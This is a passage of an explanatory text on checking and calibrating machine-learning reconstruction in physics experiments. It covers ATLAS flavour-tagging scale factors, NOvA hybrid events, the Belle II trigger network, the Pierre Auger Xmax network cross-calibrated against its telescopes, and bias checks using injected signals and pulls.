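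A single fit to 390 categories of events then determines 20 efficiencies and 40 corrections to the simulated mix. The corrections range from about 0.7 to 1.3, so parts of the simulated mix were wrong by up to about 30%. Ignoring such an error can shift the measured efficiency. Suppose the simulation predicts 8,000 bottom jets in a sample that really contains 7,700. If the network finds 70% of the real jets, or 5,390, the analyst would divide by 8,000 and calculate an efficiency of 67.4%.

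ATLAS divides the GN2 score into six intervals, named after the cumulative share of simulated bottom jets they contain. The 0–65% interval holds the 65% of bottom jets with the highest scores. The measured scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3 across all intervals and momenta. Their precision varies much more. For jets with transverse momenta of 60–140 GeV, the uncertainty is 0.9% in the 0–65% interval and 7.8% in the 90–100% interval, where bottom jets look most like light jets. For jets of 20–40 GeV in the 90–100% interval, it reaches 25%.

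The best value, 0.9%, shows how little of the uncertainty comes from counting:

| Source, for jets of 60–140 GeV in the 0–65% interval | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Simulation of single top quarks | 0.6% |
| Simulation of top-quark pairs | 0.5% |
| Number of real events | 0.4% |
| Detector, including jet energies | 0.3% |
| Number of simulated events | 0.1% |

Reconstructed electrons that don't come from a W or Z decay add an unexpected uncertainty of 1–7% to the efficiency for low-momentum jets (20–40 GeV), even though they appear in only about one event in a thousand. ATLAS estimated their number from pairs of leptons with the same charge, and in the 2022 data it found up to 5.5 times as many as the simulation predicted.

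ATLAS also ran the fit on simulated samples with altered mixes of jets. The fit recovered the known efficiencies with negligible bias, which supports the fitting method. This closure test doesn't check whether real top-quark events resemble the simulated ones.

### Charm jets from W bosons

A second measurement uses events in which one W boson decays to two quarks. About half of these decays produce a charm quark. *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) assigns four jets to the two top quarks without using flavour information, by finding the arrangement that best matches the known masses of the top quark and W boson.

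The rest of the method resembles tag and probe. To measure bottom jets, ATLAS requires one of the two expected bottom jets to have a GN2 score in the 0–65% interval and tests the other. To measure charm jets, it requires both expected bottom jets to be in that interval and tests the jets from the W. The results for the 0–65% interval are:

| Jet transverse momentum | Scale factor, bottom jets | Scale factor, charm jets |
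|---|---|---|
| 20–40 GeV | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 1.34 ± 0.23 |
| 40–60 GeV | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 1.23 ± 0.21 |
| 60–140 GeV | 0.976 ± 0.017 | 1.07 ± 0.13 |
| 140–250 GeV | 0.961 ± 0.016 | 1.74 ± 0.56 |

In this interval, GN2 finds slightly fewer bottom jets in data than in simulation, and it probably misidentifies more charm jets as bottom jets. All four charm-jet factors are above 1, though none is far above 1 compared with its uncertainty. They share some systematic errors, so the pattern is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. The bottom-jet factors agree well with those from events with two leptons, and ATLAS combined the two sets.

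Misassigned jets are a problem in the charm measurement because a real bottom jet mistaken for a W jet is very likely to pass. The fit gave 1.56 ± 0.22 times as many of these bottom jets as the simulation predicted. If ATLAS had kept the simulated number, it might have counted the extra bottom jets as misidentified charm jets.

The calibration also depends on the event generator, so measuring an efficiency in real data reduces the dependence on simulation but does not remove it. Replacing Pythia with Herwig changes bottom-jet factors by up to 26% and charm-jet factors by up to 13%. The largest changes for bottom jets are in the 90–100% interval, which contains many light jets.

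### Light jets and a modified tagger

Light jets come from light quarks or gluons, and GN2 rejects them so well that few remain to measure. Suppose a sample contains 5,000 bottom jets and 95,000 light jets. A network that keeps 70% of the bottom jets and one in 500 light jets accepts 3,500 bottom jets and 190 light jets. A 5% error in the number of accepted bottom jets would be 175 jets, almost as many as the light jets the analyst is trying to count.

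*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* describes how ATLAS measures how often its tagger accepts light jets. ATLAS uses a modified version of the tagger and jets produced together with a Z boson. The modified version receives transformed track variables, so it recognises far fewer bottom and charm jets but accepts nearly the same share of light jets. ATLAS then fits the mass of the particles that seem to come from a decay inside the jet, and extrapolates the result to the normal tagger.

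The light-jet calibration is the least direct of the three, because it tests a slightly different tagger from the one analysts use. Extrapolating the result to the standard tagger is one of the main uncertainties. For the 2022–2023 data, the scale factors are compatible with 1 in the 90–100% interval and between 1.3 and 1.5 in most of the others, where GN2 mistakes light jets for bottom jets 30–50% more often than the simulation predicts. With a factor of 1.4, an analysis that expected 1,000 misidentified light jets from the uncorrected simulation would actually have 1,400.

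### Does a better tagger agree less well with simulation?

Even with these corrections, GN2 outperforms its predecessor, DL1d. In data from 2015–2018, at a setting that keeps 70% of bottom jets, it rejects charm jets 3.5 times better and light jets 1.8 times better. The sources disagree about how well the simulation predicts GN2's performance.

ATLAS found similar agreement between data and simulation for GN2 and DL1d, and *Transforming Flavour Tagging with the ATLAS Detector* (Gavin, Burger and Vecchio, 2026) describes the performance of the transformer taggers as well modelled. But the thesis *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) reports larger differences between data and simulation, and larger uncertainties on the scale factors, for transformers than for earlier taggers.

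The two comparisons differ, and both can be right for different kinds of jet. The thesis compares GN2's rejection of light jets with that of an older tagger, DL1r. The light-jet factors of 1.3–1.5 fit the concern raised in the thesis, while the bottom-jet factors near 1 in the 0–65% interval fit the more favourable view.

ATLAS compared how much the efficiencies of the GN2 and DL1d taggers changed when it replaced the usual simulation with one from another event generator, Herwig or Sherpa, at settings that keep 70% and 85% of bottom jets. For light jets, GN2's efficiency changed less than DL1d's in all four comparisons. For charm jets, it changed less in two and more in two. The worst case was Herwig at the 70% setting, where GN2's acceptance of charm jets fell by 9.6%, compared with 4.9% for DL1d.

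Each scale factor is defined relative to one particular simulation, so these differences mean that an analyst using another simulation needs a second correction. Without it, if an analyst applied a charm factor derived with Pythia to a Herwig sample with a 9.6% lower acceptance, the predicted number of charm jets would be 9.6% too low. ATLAS therefore supplies simulation-to-simulation factors that convert between generators.

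### GN3

ATLAS does not appear to have calibrated GN3, the successor to GN2, in real data yet. Biswas (2026), in *Tagging at ATLAS with GN3*, writes that ATLAS designed GN3 for the conditions of the LHC's second and third runs, but that GN2 remains the baseline for current data. Froch (2026), in *Multi-task, Multi-modal Transformers for Jet Flavour Tagging in ATLAS*, reports that GN3 finds 5.2 percentage points more of the bottom jets than GN2 at the same background rejection, but does not mention a calibration. Gavin and colleagues present calibration results for the transformer taggers but give only expected performance for the latest version.

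GN2's scale factors can't simply be reused for GN3. GN3 also uses neutral particles and muons, and it accepts tracks that GN2 would discard, so it may be sensitive to different errors in the simulation. It will probably also be harder to calibrate, because misidentifying fewer jets helps an analysis but leaves fewer for measuring the misidentification rate. Giacalone reports that GN3 improves on GN2's rejection of charm jets by a factor of about 1.8 and of light jets by about 2.3 in simulated top-quark events. If 1,000 light jets passed GN2 in a calibration sample, only about 430 would pass GN3, and the statistical uncertainty would rise from about 3% to 5%, even before accounting for background. ATLAS already had to update its charm-jet method for GN2 because there were fewer misidentified jets to count.

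### Checking energies by momentum balance

An efficiency measurement shows whether the learned step finds a particle, but not whether the energy is right, which matters when an analyst uses a network's output directly. Physicists can check a jet's energy by comparing it with that of a well-measured particle on the opposite side of the event.

The two-jet asymmetry described earlier can't reveal an error that scales both jets equally. Physicists can detect such an error by comparing a jet with a Z boson or a photon, whose measurement doesn't depend on the jet reconstruction. They determine the Z's momentum from its two electrons or muons, and the photon's from its energy in the inner calorimeter. If the Z or photon has a transverse momentum of 100 GeV and only one jet recoils against it, the jet should also have 100 GeV.

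Additional radiation usually spoils the exact balance, so physicists compare data with simulation. Suppose that jets opposite a 100 GeV Z average 95 GeV in simulation and 93 GeV in data. The ratio of data to simulation is 0.979, so the analyst raises the jet energies in data by about 2.2%. This assumes that the simulation describes the radiation correctly, which physicists test by varying the limit on additional jets.

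A related method uses all the particles that recoil against the Z or photon, including those outside the main jet. If the reconstruction underestimates their total momentum, the event appears to have missing transverse momentum in the direction of the recoil. The response is

R = 1 + (p_miss · p_ref) / p_ref²,

where p_ref is the transverse momentum of the Z or photon and p_miss is the missing transverse momentum, both as vectors. If 3 GeV is missing opposite a 100 GeV Z, then R = 0.97. This would be a natural test for MLPF, given its larger number of events with large missing momentum.

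Momentum balance can also reveal prior dependence if the analyst groups events by the momentum of the Z or photon, which stands in for the unknown true value. In the earlier Gaussian example, the network's energies would be too low on average opposite a 90 GeV Z and too high opposite a 10 GeV Z. The ratio of data to simulation could still be exactly 1 at every momentum, so the analyst has to check the response itself as well as the ratio.

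Jets opposite a photon or Z come mostly from quarks, whereas gluon jets are more common in many other samples. A network that uses the contents of a jet could be accurate for only one kind. Jet energies also affect the efficiency calibrations. The largest jet-energy variation in ATLAS's semileptonic measurement changed some bottom-jet scale factors by up to 15%.

### Hybrid events

Some particles are hard to isolate in real data. NOvA, a neutrino experiment with one detector near Chicago and another 810 km away in Minnesota, studies muon neutrinos that change into electron neutrinos on the way. A neural network classifies the interactions by the pattern of light they produce in the detector. The beam starts out almost entirely as muon neutrinos, so the near detector records many muon-neutrino interactions, but physicists can't easily collect a pure sample of the much rarer electron-neutrino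 interactions.

NOvA builds one from parts. When a muon neutrino hits a nucleus, it produces a muon and a spray of hadrons. An electron neutrino of the same energy produces an electron and a similar spray. The spray is difficult to simulate because the particles interact inside the nucleus, while physicists understand an electron's shower much better. The procedure is:

1. Select a real muon-neutrino interaction with a clear muon.
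2. Remove the signals that the muon left.
3. Insert a simulated electron with the same starting point and direction, and matching energy.
4. Run the classifier on the result.
5. Do the same with simulated muon-neutrino interactions, and compare the efficiencies.

The electron is simulated in both samples, so a difference in efficiency must come mainly from the spray of hadrons. For example, if the classifier accepted 84% of 5,000 hybrids made from real events and 85% of those made from simulated events, the ratio would be 0.988 ± 0.006. The classifier would be slightly less efficient with real hadrons than with simulated ones.

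The test can't detect an error in the simulated electron, because the same error would appear in both samples. To check electron-like showers, NOvA uses cosmic-ray muons that radiate energetic photons, removing the muon's track and keeping the real shower. Removing a muon can also introduce errors, because muon and hadron signals overlap near the starting point and the software may remove too much or too little. Treating real and simulated events identically cancels some of this error. Hybrids also represent only interactions in which the muon was clear enough to identify and remove.

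### A trigger network at Belle II

*Real-time graph neural networks on FPGAs for the Belle II electromagnetic calorimeter* (Haide, Neu and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned step with the existing algorithm on known particles in real collisions. Belle II's hardware trigger groups calorimeter signals into clusters to help decide which events to keep. The existing algorithm uses fixed rules and can process at most six clusters. The learned step, a graph neural network, also estimates whether each cluster is signal or background. It runs on a programmable chip alongside the existing trigger but doesn't yet influence any decision, because it takes 3.17 microseconds and the limit for this part of the trigger is 1.22 microseconds.

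The researchers used collisions from December 2024 that produced a pair of muons or an electron and a positron. Each muon leaves about 0.2 GeV in the calorimeter, so muons are a good test at low energy. The slower, more detailed reconstruction found clusters and matched them to tracks, and the researchers counted how many of these clusters each trigger algorithm had also found.

Both algorithms found nearly 100% of muons in the central and forward parts of the calorimeter, but below 0.3 GeV the network lost about 2% because of the cut on its signal score. The researchers had set this cut to keep 97.5% of simulated signal clusters between 0.15 and 0.25 GeV, so they had chosen to accept a loss of about this size. When they removed the cut, the network's efficiency rose to almost 100%, which matched the existing algorithm in the forward part and was slightly higher elsewhere.

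The loss was larger in data than in simulation. Most simulated muon events contained only the two muon clusters, while the real ones often had additional clusters from stray beam particles. The classifier relies heavily on timing relative to the most energetic part of the event, and it keeps fewer signal clusters when an event has many clusters. Haide and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loss to beam background. This explanation is consistent with the simulation, though simulated muon events with the same background would test it more directly.

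For electrons and positrons, which have much more energy, the cut had no effect and the two efficiencies agreed. The network measured their directions considerably better than the existing algorithm, but its energy resolution was slightly worse in both samples. For muons, the relative spread in data was 6.7% for the network and 6.4% for the existing algorithm.

In simulation, the cut also removed about 50–70% of low-energy background clusters, depending on the part of the detector. In real events dominated by background, it reduced the rate of a two-cluster trigger by up to 20%. Whether this is worth losing 2% of the weakest signals depends on the search. A looser cut might be better for a search for particles that produce only one or two faint clusters.

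### Outside the calibration sample

The Belle II result shows that the same network with the same cut can have different efficiencies in different surroundings. This is also a problem for scale factors, because physicists measure them with one kind of event and apply them to another. ATLAS states that its flavour-tagging corrections assume the factors don't depend on the process that produced the jet.

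Suppose a network's scale factor is 0.99 for isolated muons and 0.90 for muons near a jet, and the simulated efficiency is the same for both. If 2% of the muons in the Z sample are near a jet, the average factor is 0.988. In a sample of top-quark events where 30% are near a jet, the correct average is 0.963. Applying the Z result to the top-quark sample would overestimate the efficiency by 2.6%, even though the tag-and-probe measurement was correct.

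These measurements also cover a limited energy range. ATLAS measured GN2's bottom-jet efficiency for transverse momenta of 20–400 GeV, but trained the network on jets up to 6 TeV. A search for a very heavy particle may need jets far above the measured range, where analysts have to rely on simulation to predict how the efficiency changes. Even if the measured factor is close to 1 at the top of the range, it may not be at several times that momentum. Distance is limited in a similar way. Muons from Z decays start at the collision point, so they can't be used to measure how well a network finds muons produced several centimetres away.

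Dividing the sample into smaller groups helps if the sample contains enough events. ATLAS measures scale factors for its quark–gluon tagger in ranges of both momentum and angle (*Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger*, 2025). But each factor is an average within its range. Within GN2's 0–65% interval, for example, ATLAS had to lower the weight of simulated bottom jets with scores above 6 by 2.4% and raise the weight of those below 6 by 5.1% to match data. A single factor for the interval would correct the total number of jets but not the distribution of their scores, which matters if an analyst later feeds the score into another network.

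*A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) addresses this by shifting the simulated scores until their distribution matches the data, instead of assigning a weight to each interval. The analyst can then choose any threshold. ATLAS tested the method on DL1r and compared the resulting scale factors with those from the usual fit at four settings. The analyst must still assume that the shift derived from the calibration sample also applies to jets in other events.

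An average scale factor is most likely to bias a measurement when the efficiency varies with the quantity being measured, as in the earlier example of decay distances. To measure the distance between muons and jets, for instance, an analyst would need a separate scale factor for each range of that distance, taken from a sample with enough known muons close to jets.

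## Calibrating against an independent detector

Tag and probe needs particles of known identity, and nobody has a sample of known nuclei at the energies of the rarest cosmic rays. Some experiments have a second detector that measures the same quantity in a different way. Physicists can compare the network's estimates with that detector's measurements for events that both detectors recorded, then correct the network by the average difference. Unlike momentum balance within one detector, this method doesn't need a second particle. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina used it for a network that estimates how deep in the atmosphere a cosmic-ray shower reaches its largest size.

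### Air showers and the mass of a nucleus

These cosmic rays are atomic nuclei from space with energies of 3–100 EeV. One EeV is 10¹⁸ electronvolts, about 150,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC. Each nucleus collides with the air and produces particles that collide in turn, forming an air shower. The shower grows until its electrons and photons have too little energy to produce more particles, then dies away.

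Xmax is the depth at which the shower is largest, measured as the mass of air the shower has crossed, in grams per square centimetre. A vertical shower crosses about 875 g/cm² before it reaches Auger's ground detectors, and the average Xmax at these energies is 750–800 g/cm².

A nucleus with A protons and neutrons behaves roughly like A separate particles, each with 1/A of the energy. Showers with less energy peak earlier, so heavy nuclei have a smaller Xmax. Simulations predict that the average Xmax for one kind of nucleus grows by 55–60 g/cm² when the energy rises tenfold. This gives an approximate rule:

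average Xmax for mass A = average Xmax for protons − 58 × log₁₀ A.

By this rule, iron showers (A = 56) peak about 100 g/cm² earlier than proton showers. They also vary less, because fluctuations in the many smaller showers average out. Xmax fluctuates too much for physicists to identify the nucleus from a single shower, so they study its average and spread over many showers.

### Telescopes and water tanks

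Auger's telescopes measure Xmax directly by recording the ultraviolet light that nitrogen emits along the shower's path. They work only on dark, moonless nights, about 15% of the time. The surface detector, about 1,600 water tanks spaced 1.5 km apart, runs almost continuously. Particles that cross a tank produce flashes of light, which three sensors record in 25-nanosecond steps. But the tanks only sample the particles that reach the ground, so physicists must infer Xmax.

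Much of the information is in the timing. Muons tend to arrive early and leave sharp spikes. Electrons and photons scatter on the way down, so their signals arrive later and more spread out, and the spread grows with distance from Xmax.

*Deep-Learning based Reconstruction of the Shower Maximum Xmax* (Pierre Auger Collaboration, 2021) describes a network that uses these signals. It receives data from a grid of 13 × 13 tanks around the one with the largest signal:

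- three microseconds of signal from each sensor
- the arrival time of the first particles at each tank
- a map of which tanks were working.

One part of the network reduces each tank's signals to ten numbers, using the same weights for every tank. Another part combines these numbers across the grid and returns Xmax.

Auger trained the network on about 400,000 simulated events, with equal shares of hydrogen, helium, oxygen and iron. All the simulations used EPOS-LHC, one of several models of how hadrons interact at energies beyond the reach of accelerators. During training, the software randomly switched off tanks and sensors and varied the signal level at which sensors saturate, to imitate real operating conditions.

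### An offset larger than the models had suggested

Auger then tested the trained network on showers from other interaction models, much as collider physicists compare event generators. Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement of the Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles*, repeated these tests and compared the network with the telescopes:

| Showers | Average shift in the network's Xmax |
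|---|---|
| EPOS-LHC (used in training) | None visible |
| QGSJetII-04 | −5 g/cm² |
| Sibyll 2.3c | −12 g/cm² |
| Real showers, relative to the telescopes | −31.7 ± 0.7 g/cm² |

The earlier study had found about −15 g/cm² for another version of Sibyll. In both studies the average depended on the model, while the resolution barely changed.

The comparison with the telescopes used 1,642 events from 2004–2017. Abdul Halim and colleagues selected them from about 25,000 by requiring clear skies, well-measured showers and good data from the tanks. They also kept only showers whose position and direction would have let the telescopes see nearly the whole range of Xmax. This avoids a bias from the telescopes' limited field of view. A telescope that can see only the upper part of a shower's path measures Xmax only for showers that peak early, which favours heavy nuclei.

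The offset did not depend significantly on energy. *Inference of the Mass Composition of Cosmic Rays* (2024), a companion paper by the same group, limits any change to less than 6 g/cm² for a tenfold rise in energy. The correlation between the two detectors was 0.70, close to the 0.73 expected from simulation. The 2021 study found an offset of 30.0 ± 0.6 g/cm² in 3,109 events with a looser selection. This suggests that the offset doesn't depend much on the selection, though it isn't independent confirmation because the samples overlap.

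The real offset was about twice the largest shift between models. If Auger had used the differences between models as the uncertainty, it would have quoted about 15 g/cm² when the actual error was about 32 g/cm².

### How the calibration works

On events that both detectors recorded, the average difference between network and telescopes is

average difference = network bias − telescope bias.

Subtracting this difference from the network's output leaves only the telescope bias, whatever caused the difference. Auger added 31.7 g/cm² to the network's value for each of 48,824 surface-detector showers, most of which the telescopes had not measured.

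Before calibration, the result depended on the interaction model used in training. Afterwards, the main uncertainty, roughly 10 g/cm², comes from the telescopes' own scale. Abdul Halim and colleagues added 2 g/cm² for the offset and 1 g/cm² because the network can be checked against the telescopes only at night. They also allowed for the possibility that the offset changes with energy. The total uncertainty on the average Xmax is 9–13 g/cm². By the approximate rule, a 10 g/cm² error changes the inferred mass by a factor of about 1.5.

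The method requires a reference whose errors don't come from the simulation used to train the network. Auger's telescopes are a good choice because they observe the shower's growth and decay directly. A second network may not be a good choice, because two networks trained on similar simulated showers can agree because they share an error. Hahn (2025), in *Reconstruction of the depth of the shower maximum of air showers*, trained a similar network for a smaller array with tanks 750 m apart. Above 3 EeV, its uncalibrated results differed from those of a network for the main array by only 4.1 ± 1.6 g/cm² on average, but it needed a correction of 24.5 ± 1.6 g/cm² to match the telescopes.

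The comparison should also group events by a quantity other than the two Xmax values. Grouping by the measured quantity can distort the apparent bias, as with the jets in the Gaussian example. Auger grouped the showers by energy.

### Correcting for detector ageing

A constant offset can't remove an error that changes with time. Auger's tanks have operated outdoors since 2004, and their water, reflective linings and electronics age. Auger monitors this ageing with the muons that constantly cross each tank, dividing the area of a typical muon pulse by its height to get a rough measure of the pulse's duration. The average ratio fell from 3.20 to 2.95 over the years, but stayed at 3.20 in the simulated tanks. The network's average Xmax fell by about 1 g/cm² per year.

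Abdul Halim and colleagues corrected each event using the average ratio in the tanks that recorded it. Particles in slanting showers travel further through the water, so the correction depends on the shower's angle from the vertical, θ. For each unit of change in the ratio, it is

152.6 − 135.1 × cos θ g/cm².

At 40 degrees this is about 49 g/cm², so the fall of 0.25 in the ratio lowered the network's Xmax by about 12 g/cm². A constant offset alone would have made showers recorded early seem about 6 g/cm² too deep and those recorded late about 6 g/cm² too shallow. After the correction, the uncertainty from ageing was below 0.5 g/cm².

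Smaller corrections accounted for the season, the time of day, the shower's compass direction and its distance from the nearest tanks. All of them used only surface-detector data, so the telescopes could test them independently. The correlation with the telescope measurements increased after every correction. Together with stricter event selection, the corrections raised it from 0.62 to 0.70, which is good evidence that they removed real errors.

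Hahn corrected the recorded signals before passing them to the network. This addresses the cause more directly, because it makes the ageing tanks' signals resemble the simulated ones.

The telescopes also age. *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV* (Pierre Auger Collaboration, 2026) reports that the average Xmax they measured rose by about 0.5 g/cm² per year. Correcting for changes in the optics halves this drift, but the cause of the rest is unknown. The collaboration considers the scale stable to within 2 g/cm² over 17 years, which is small compared with the total uncertainty.

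### Heavier nuclei by mistake

Without calibration, Auger would have concluded that cosmic rays are much heavier. By the approximate rule, an offset of −31.7 g/cm² multiplies the inferred mass by 10^(31.7/58), or about 3.5. Interpreted with EPOS-LHC, the calibrated data correspond to a typical mass of about 4 (helium) near 10 EeV and about 14 (nitrogen) near 50 EeV. The uncalibrated data would have given about 14 (nitrogen) and 49 (close to iron) at the same energies.

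The trend towards heavier nuclei would have remained, because a constant offset doesn't change how Xmax varies with energy. The network's average Xmax rises by 24.1 ± 1.2 g/cm² for a tenfold increase in energy, and the telescopes' by 26 ± 2 g/cm² over the same range. This agreement is more informative than agreement between the averages, which *Energy evolution of cosmic-ray mass and intensity* (2025) describes as consistent "by construction".

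### The missing muons

The direction of the offset fits a known problem with shower simulations, which produce too few muons. Heavier nuclei produce showers with more muons and a smaller Xmax. A network trained on muon-poor simulations is therefore likely to return too small an Xmax for real showers, because their extra muons make them resemble simulated showers from heavier nuclei.

Abdul Halim and colleagues tested this idea with Sibyll★, a modified model that produces about 40% more muons in proton showers than the standard version. On these showers, the network's offset was −40 g/cm², so missing muons could account for the whole effect. But the modifications were made to add muons, and it isn't clear that they are realistic. Errors in the simulated tanks or the telescopes' scale could also contribute.

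*Testing Model Predictions of Depth of Air-Shower Maximum and Signals* (Vícha, 2023) found the deficit without using the network. The study jointly fitted Xmax from the telescopes and the signal size on the ground in 2,297 events that both detectors recorded. The simulations matched the data best with 15–25% more signal from muons and related particles and a larger predicted Xmax, by about 20 g/cm² for EPOS-LHC, 30 for Sibyll and 50 for QGSJet. The evidence that the models need changing exceeded five standard deviations, even with the most favourable assumptions about measurement errors.

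If the predicted Xmax should be larger, a given measured value implies a heavier nucleus than the unmodified models suggest. Cross-calibration can't determine whether the prediction should be larger, because it corrects the measured Xmax but not the model that converts Xmax into mass. The inferred composition still depends heavily on that model. In the 2026 telescope analysis, the data are consistent with no iron at any energy when interpreted with Sibyll 2.3e, but with EPOS LHC-R, a newer version of EPOS, iron makes up about half of the nuclei at the highest energies.

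### The spread of Xmax

Adding 31.7 g/cm² to every value moves the average but leaves the spread unchanged. The spread of the network's output depends on three terms:

variance of output = variance of true Xmax + variance of errors + 2 × covariance of true Xmax and error.

Random errors widen the distribution, but training on squared error pulls predictions towards the average, which narrows it. In simulation at 3 EeV, the network's predictions were up to 10 g/cm² too small for protons and 10–15 g/cm² too large for iron, so the covariance between the error and the true value is negative.

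Abdul Halim and colleagues found in simulation that the last two terms roughly cancel or are small compared with the true variation, so they used the spread of the output directly, without calibrating it against the telescopes. To limit the pull towards the average, they kept only combinations of energy and angle for which the simulated bias was below 10 g/cm² for both protons and iron. This removed more than half of the showers below 5 EeV.

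The spread is less secure than the average because it still relies on simulation. In the lowest energy range it is 48.8 g/cm², with a systematic uncertainty of +9.1 and −4.8. Above 79 EeV it is 21.8 g/cm², with an uncertainty of +6.8 and −4.8. Much of the uncertainty at high energy comes from Sibyll★, for which the network underestimated the spread by about 5 g/cm². Still, the measured spread agrees well with the telescopes' at energies where both have enough events. This agreement is a real test of the measurement because the calibration did not force it.

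### Few reference events at the highest energies

The network is most useful at the highest energies, where the reference data are sparsest. Between 32 and 40 EeV, the network sample contains 455 showers and the telescope sample 50. Above 63 EeV, even the network sample contains only 80. The offset is therefore measured mainly with lower-energy showers. If the offset changed by 6 g/cm² for each tenfold rise in energy, a value correct at 5 EeV would be wrong by about 8 g/cm² at 100 EeV. Simulation predicts little bias at these energies, but relying on that prediction restores some of the dependence on simulation that the calibration was meant to remove.

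An energy-dependent offset could also create false structure. In the network data, the growth of Xmax with energy appears to change at about 6.5, 11 and 31 EeV. Abdul Halim and colleagues repeated the analysis with several calibrations that varied with energy. The evidence against a constant growth rate stayed at 4.4 standard deviations or more, but the evidence for a third change fell to about two standard deviations with the most flexible calibrations.

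The 2026 telescope analysis uses 58,453 events, most of them at lower energies. It finds one clear change near 2.4 EeV, below the range of the network study. Adding two more changes at higher energies doesn't significantly improve the fit. The telescopes recorded too few high-energy showers to rule out such changes, so this doesn't contradict the network result.

*AugerPrime* (2025) describes an upgrade of the surface detector, which will run until at least 2035. The upgrade adds new instruments to the tanks, so networks that use their signals will need a new calibration.

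## Checking the final physics result

Physicists can measure a learned step's average efficiency, resolution and bias correctly and still publish a wrong result. The earlier example of a track finder that missed all distant decays was extreme, but the result can shift even if the efficiency varies only very slightly with the measured quantity. In the last group of checks, physicists therefore run the whole analysis, from recorded signals to final number, on cases where they already know the correct result.

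### An efficiency that falls with lifetime

Suppose an experiment measures the average lifetime τ of an unstable particle. The number of decays at time t falls as e^(−t/τ). The learned step finds 90% of the particles that decay immediately. It finds slightly fewer of those that live longer, because their decay products start farther out and leave fewer hits. For each lifetime that passes, the efficiency drops by 1% of its initial value:

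ε(t) = 0.90 × (1 − 0.01 t/τ).

The simulation lacks this effect and gives 90% at all times, so the analyst makes no correction. The average of t over all decays is τ and the average of t² is 2τ², so the average time among the decays found is

(τ − 0.02τ) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.990τ.

If the reconstruction step makthe measured lifetime 1% too short, nobody would notice in a sample of 10,000 decays, because the statistical uncertainty is also 1%. A million decays reduce that uncertainty to 0.1%, so the same bias makes the result wrong by ten standard deviations.

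The same calculation works for the average of any quantity:

measured average − true average = covariance of efficiency and quantity / average efficiency.

If the efficiency doesn't vary with the quantity, the covariance is zero, no matter how low the efficiency is. In the example, the average efficiency is 89.1%, close to the expected 90%, but the lifetime is still wrong.

A bias in the measured lifetime may not be visible in the data. If the efficiency falls with decay time t as e^(−0.01 t/τ), the recorded decay times follow e^(−1.01 t/τ). This is still an exact exponential, but with a shorter lifetime, so an exponential fit would look excellent.

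### Known masses, widths and lifetimes

One check is to measure a quantity that other experiments have already measured well. If a particle decays into two much lighter ones, its reconstructed mass is proportional to the square root of the product of their momenta, so an error of 0.1% in both momenta shifts the Z boson peak by 0.1%, or 91 MeV. The width of a peak tests the resolution. The Z has a natural width of about 2.5 GeV, which the analysis should recover after allowing for detector errors. A particle such as the short-lived neutral kaon has a negligible natural width, so the width of its peak comes almost entirely from the reconstruction.

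Neither test is sensitive to efficiency. In the lifetime example, every mass peak could have the right position and width even if the efficiency were wrong. A better check in that case is to measure the known lifetime of another particle with the same learned step and fit. That particle should decay over a similar range of distances, because one that nearly always decays within 5 mm of the collision point can't test the efficiency at 50 mm.

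### Injecting signals and calculating pulls

A search for a new particle has no known answer in the data, so physicists add one. They insert a known number of simulated signal events into a background sample, run the full analysis and count how many signal events it reports. They repeat this with signals of different sizes, including zero. Suppose the average results are:

| Signal events injected | Signal events recovered |
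|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 100 | 106 |
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 388 |

These results lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of 12. The slope could mean that the background fit absorbs 6% of the signal, and the intercept could mean that the selection creates a small false signal. At 200 events the two errors cancel, so a test with only that number would pass.

The injected signals should also cover a range of masses or energies. The CMS photon-pair network described earlier originally reconstructed a range of low masses as roughly 200 MeV, and injecting a signal only at 600 MeV would not have revealed this.

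To test a learned reconstruction step, physicists have to insert the signal before that step runs. *Reducing Systematic Bias in Machine Learning Applications to Signal Extraction* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how STAR, a heavy-ion experiment in New York state, does this. STAR simulates the electrons and positrons from decays of the J/ψ, a particle made of a charm quark and its antiquark. It then embeds their signals in real collisions and reconstructs the combined events like ordinary data. Only the inserted particles are simulated, and NuGraph2, the MicroBooNE network, learned to exploit this kind of difference between simulated and real signals.

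Injection also shows whether the quoted uncertainties are right. For each simulated experiment, physicists calculate the pull:

pull = (measured value − true value) / quoted uncertainty.

Over many simulated experiments, the pulls should have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An average of 0.3 means the analysis is biased by 30% of its uncertainty. A standard deviation of 1.2 means the quoted uncertainties are too small, so a quoted one-standard-deviation interval contains the true value about 60% of the time instead of 68%. With 500 experiments, physicists can determine the average pull to about 0.04 and the standard deviation to about 0.03.

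In the lifetime example with 10,000 decays, the average pull would be about −1 only if the simulated experiments included the falling efficiency. If the same imperfect simulation were used for both the events and the efficiency correction, the average pull would be 0. Pulls computed on ordinary simulation, like a closure test, therefore check the method but not the simulation itself.

### Splitting the data

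Real data need no such assumption about efficiency. Physicists can divide them into subsamples and check that the results agree, for example between early and late running, quiet and crowded events, or different parts of the detector. For independent subsamples with results aᵢ ± σᵢ and weighted average ā, the usual measure is

χ² = Σ (aᵢ − ā)² / σᵢ²,

which should be close to the number of subsamples minus one.

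Splitting the particles by momentum is a better check than repeating the lifetime fit on only those that survive longer than τ. An exponential has the same slope everywhere, so if the efficiency also falls exponentially, the fit to the longer-lived particles gives the same wrong lifetime. Splitting by momentum can reveal the bias because the efficiency depends on distance, and a faster particle travels farther in the same time. If half the particles have twice the momentum of the rest, their lifetime would come out about 1.3% short, compared with 0.7% for the slower half. With a million decays in total, this difference is a little over three standard deviations, but with 10,000 it would be too small to detect.

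### False peaks

A selection can also make background look like a signal. Developers often train a network to separate a signal with one mass from background spread over a wide range of masses. If the network can estimate the mass from its inputs, it can score well simply by selecting events near the signal mass, and the background that survives will have a peak there.

For example, a network might keep 10% of background events at most masses but 12% in a window around the expected signal. If the window contains 10,000 background events, the network keeps 1,200. An analyst who estimates the background from the masses on both sides of the window would expect 1,000, and the excess of 200 would look like a discovery at more than six standard deviations.

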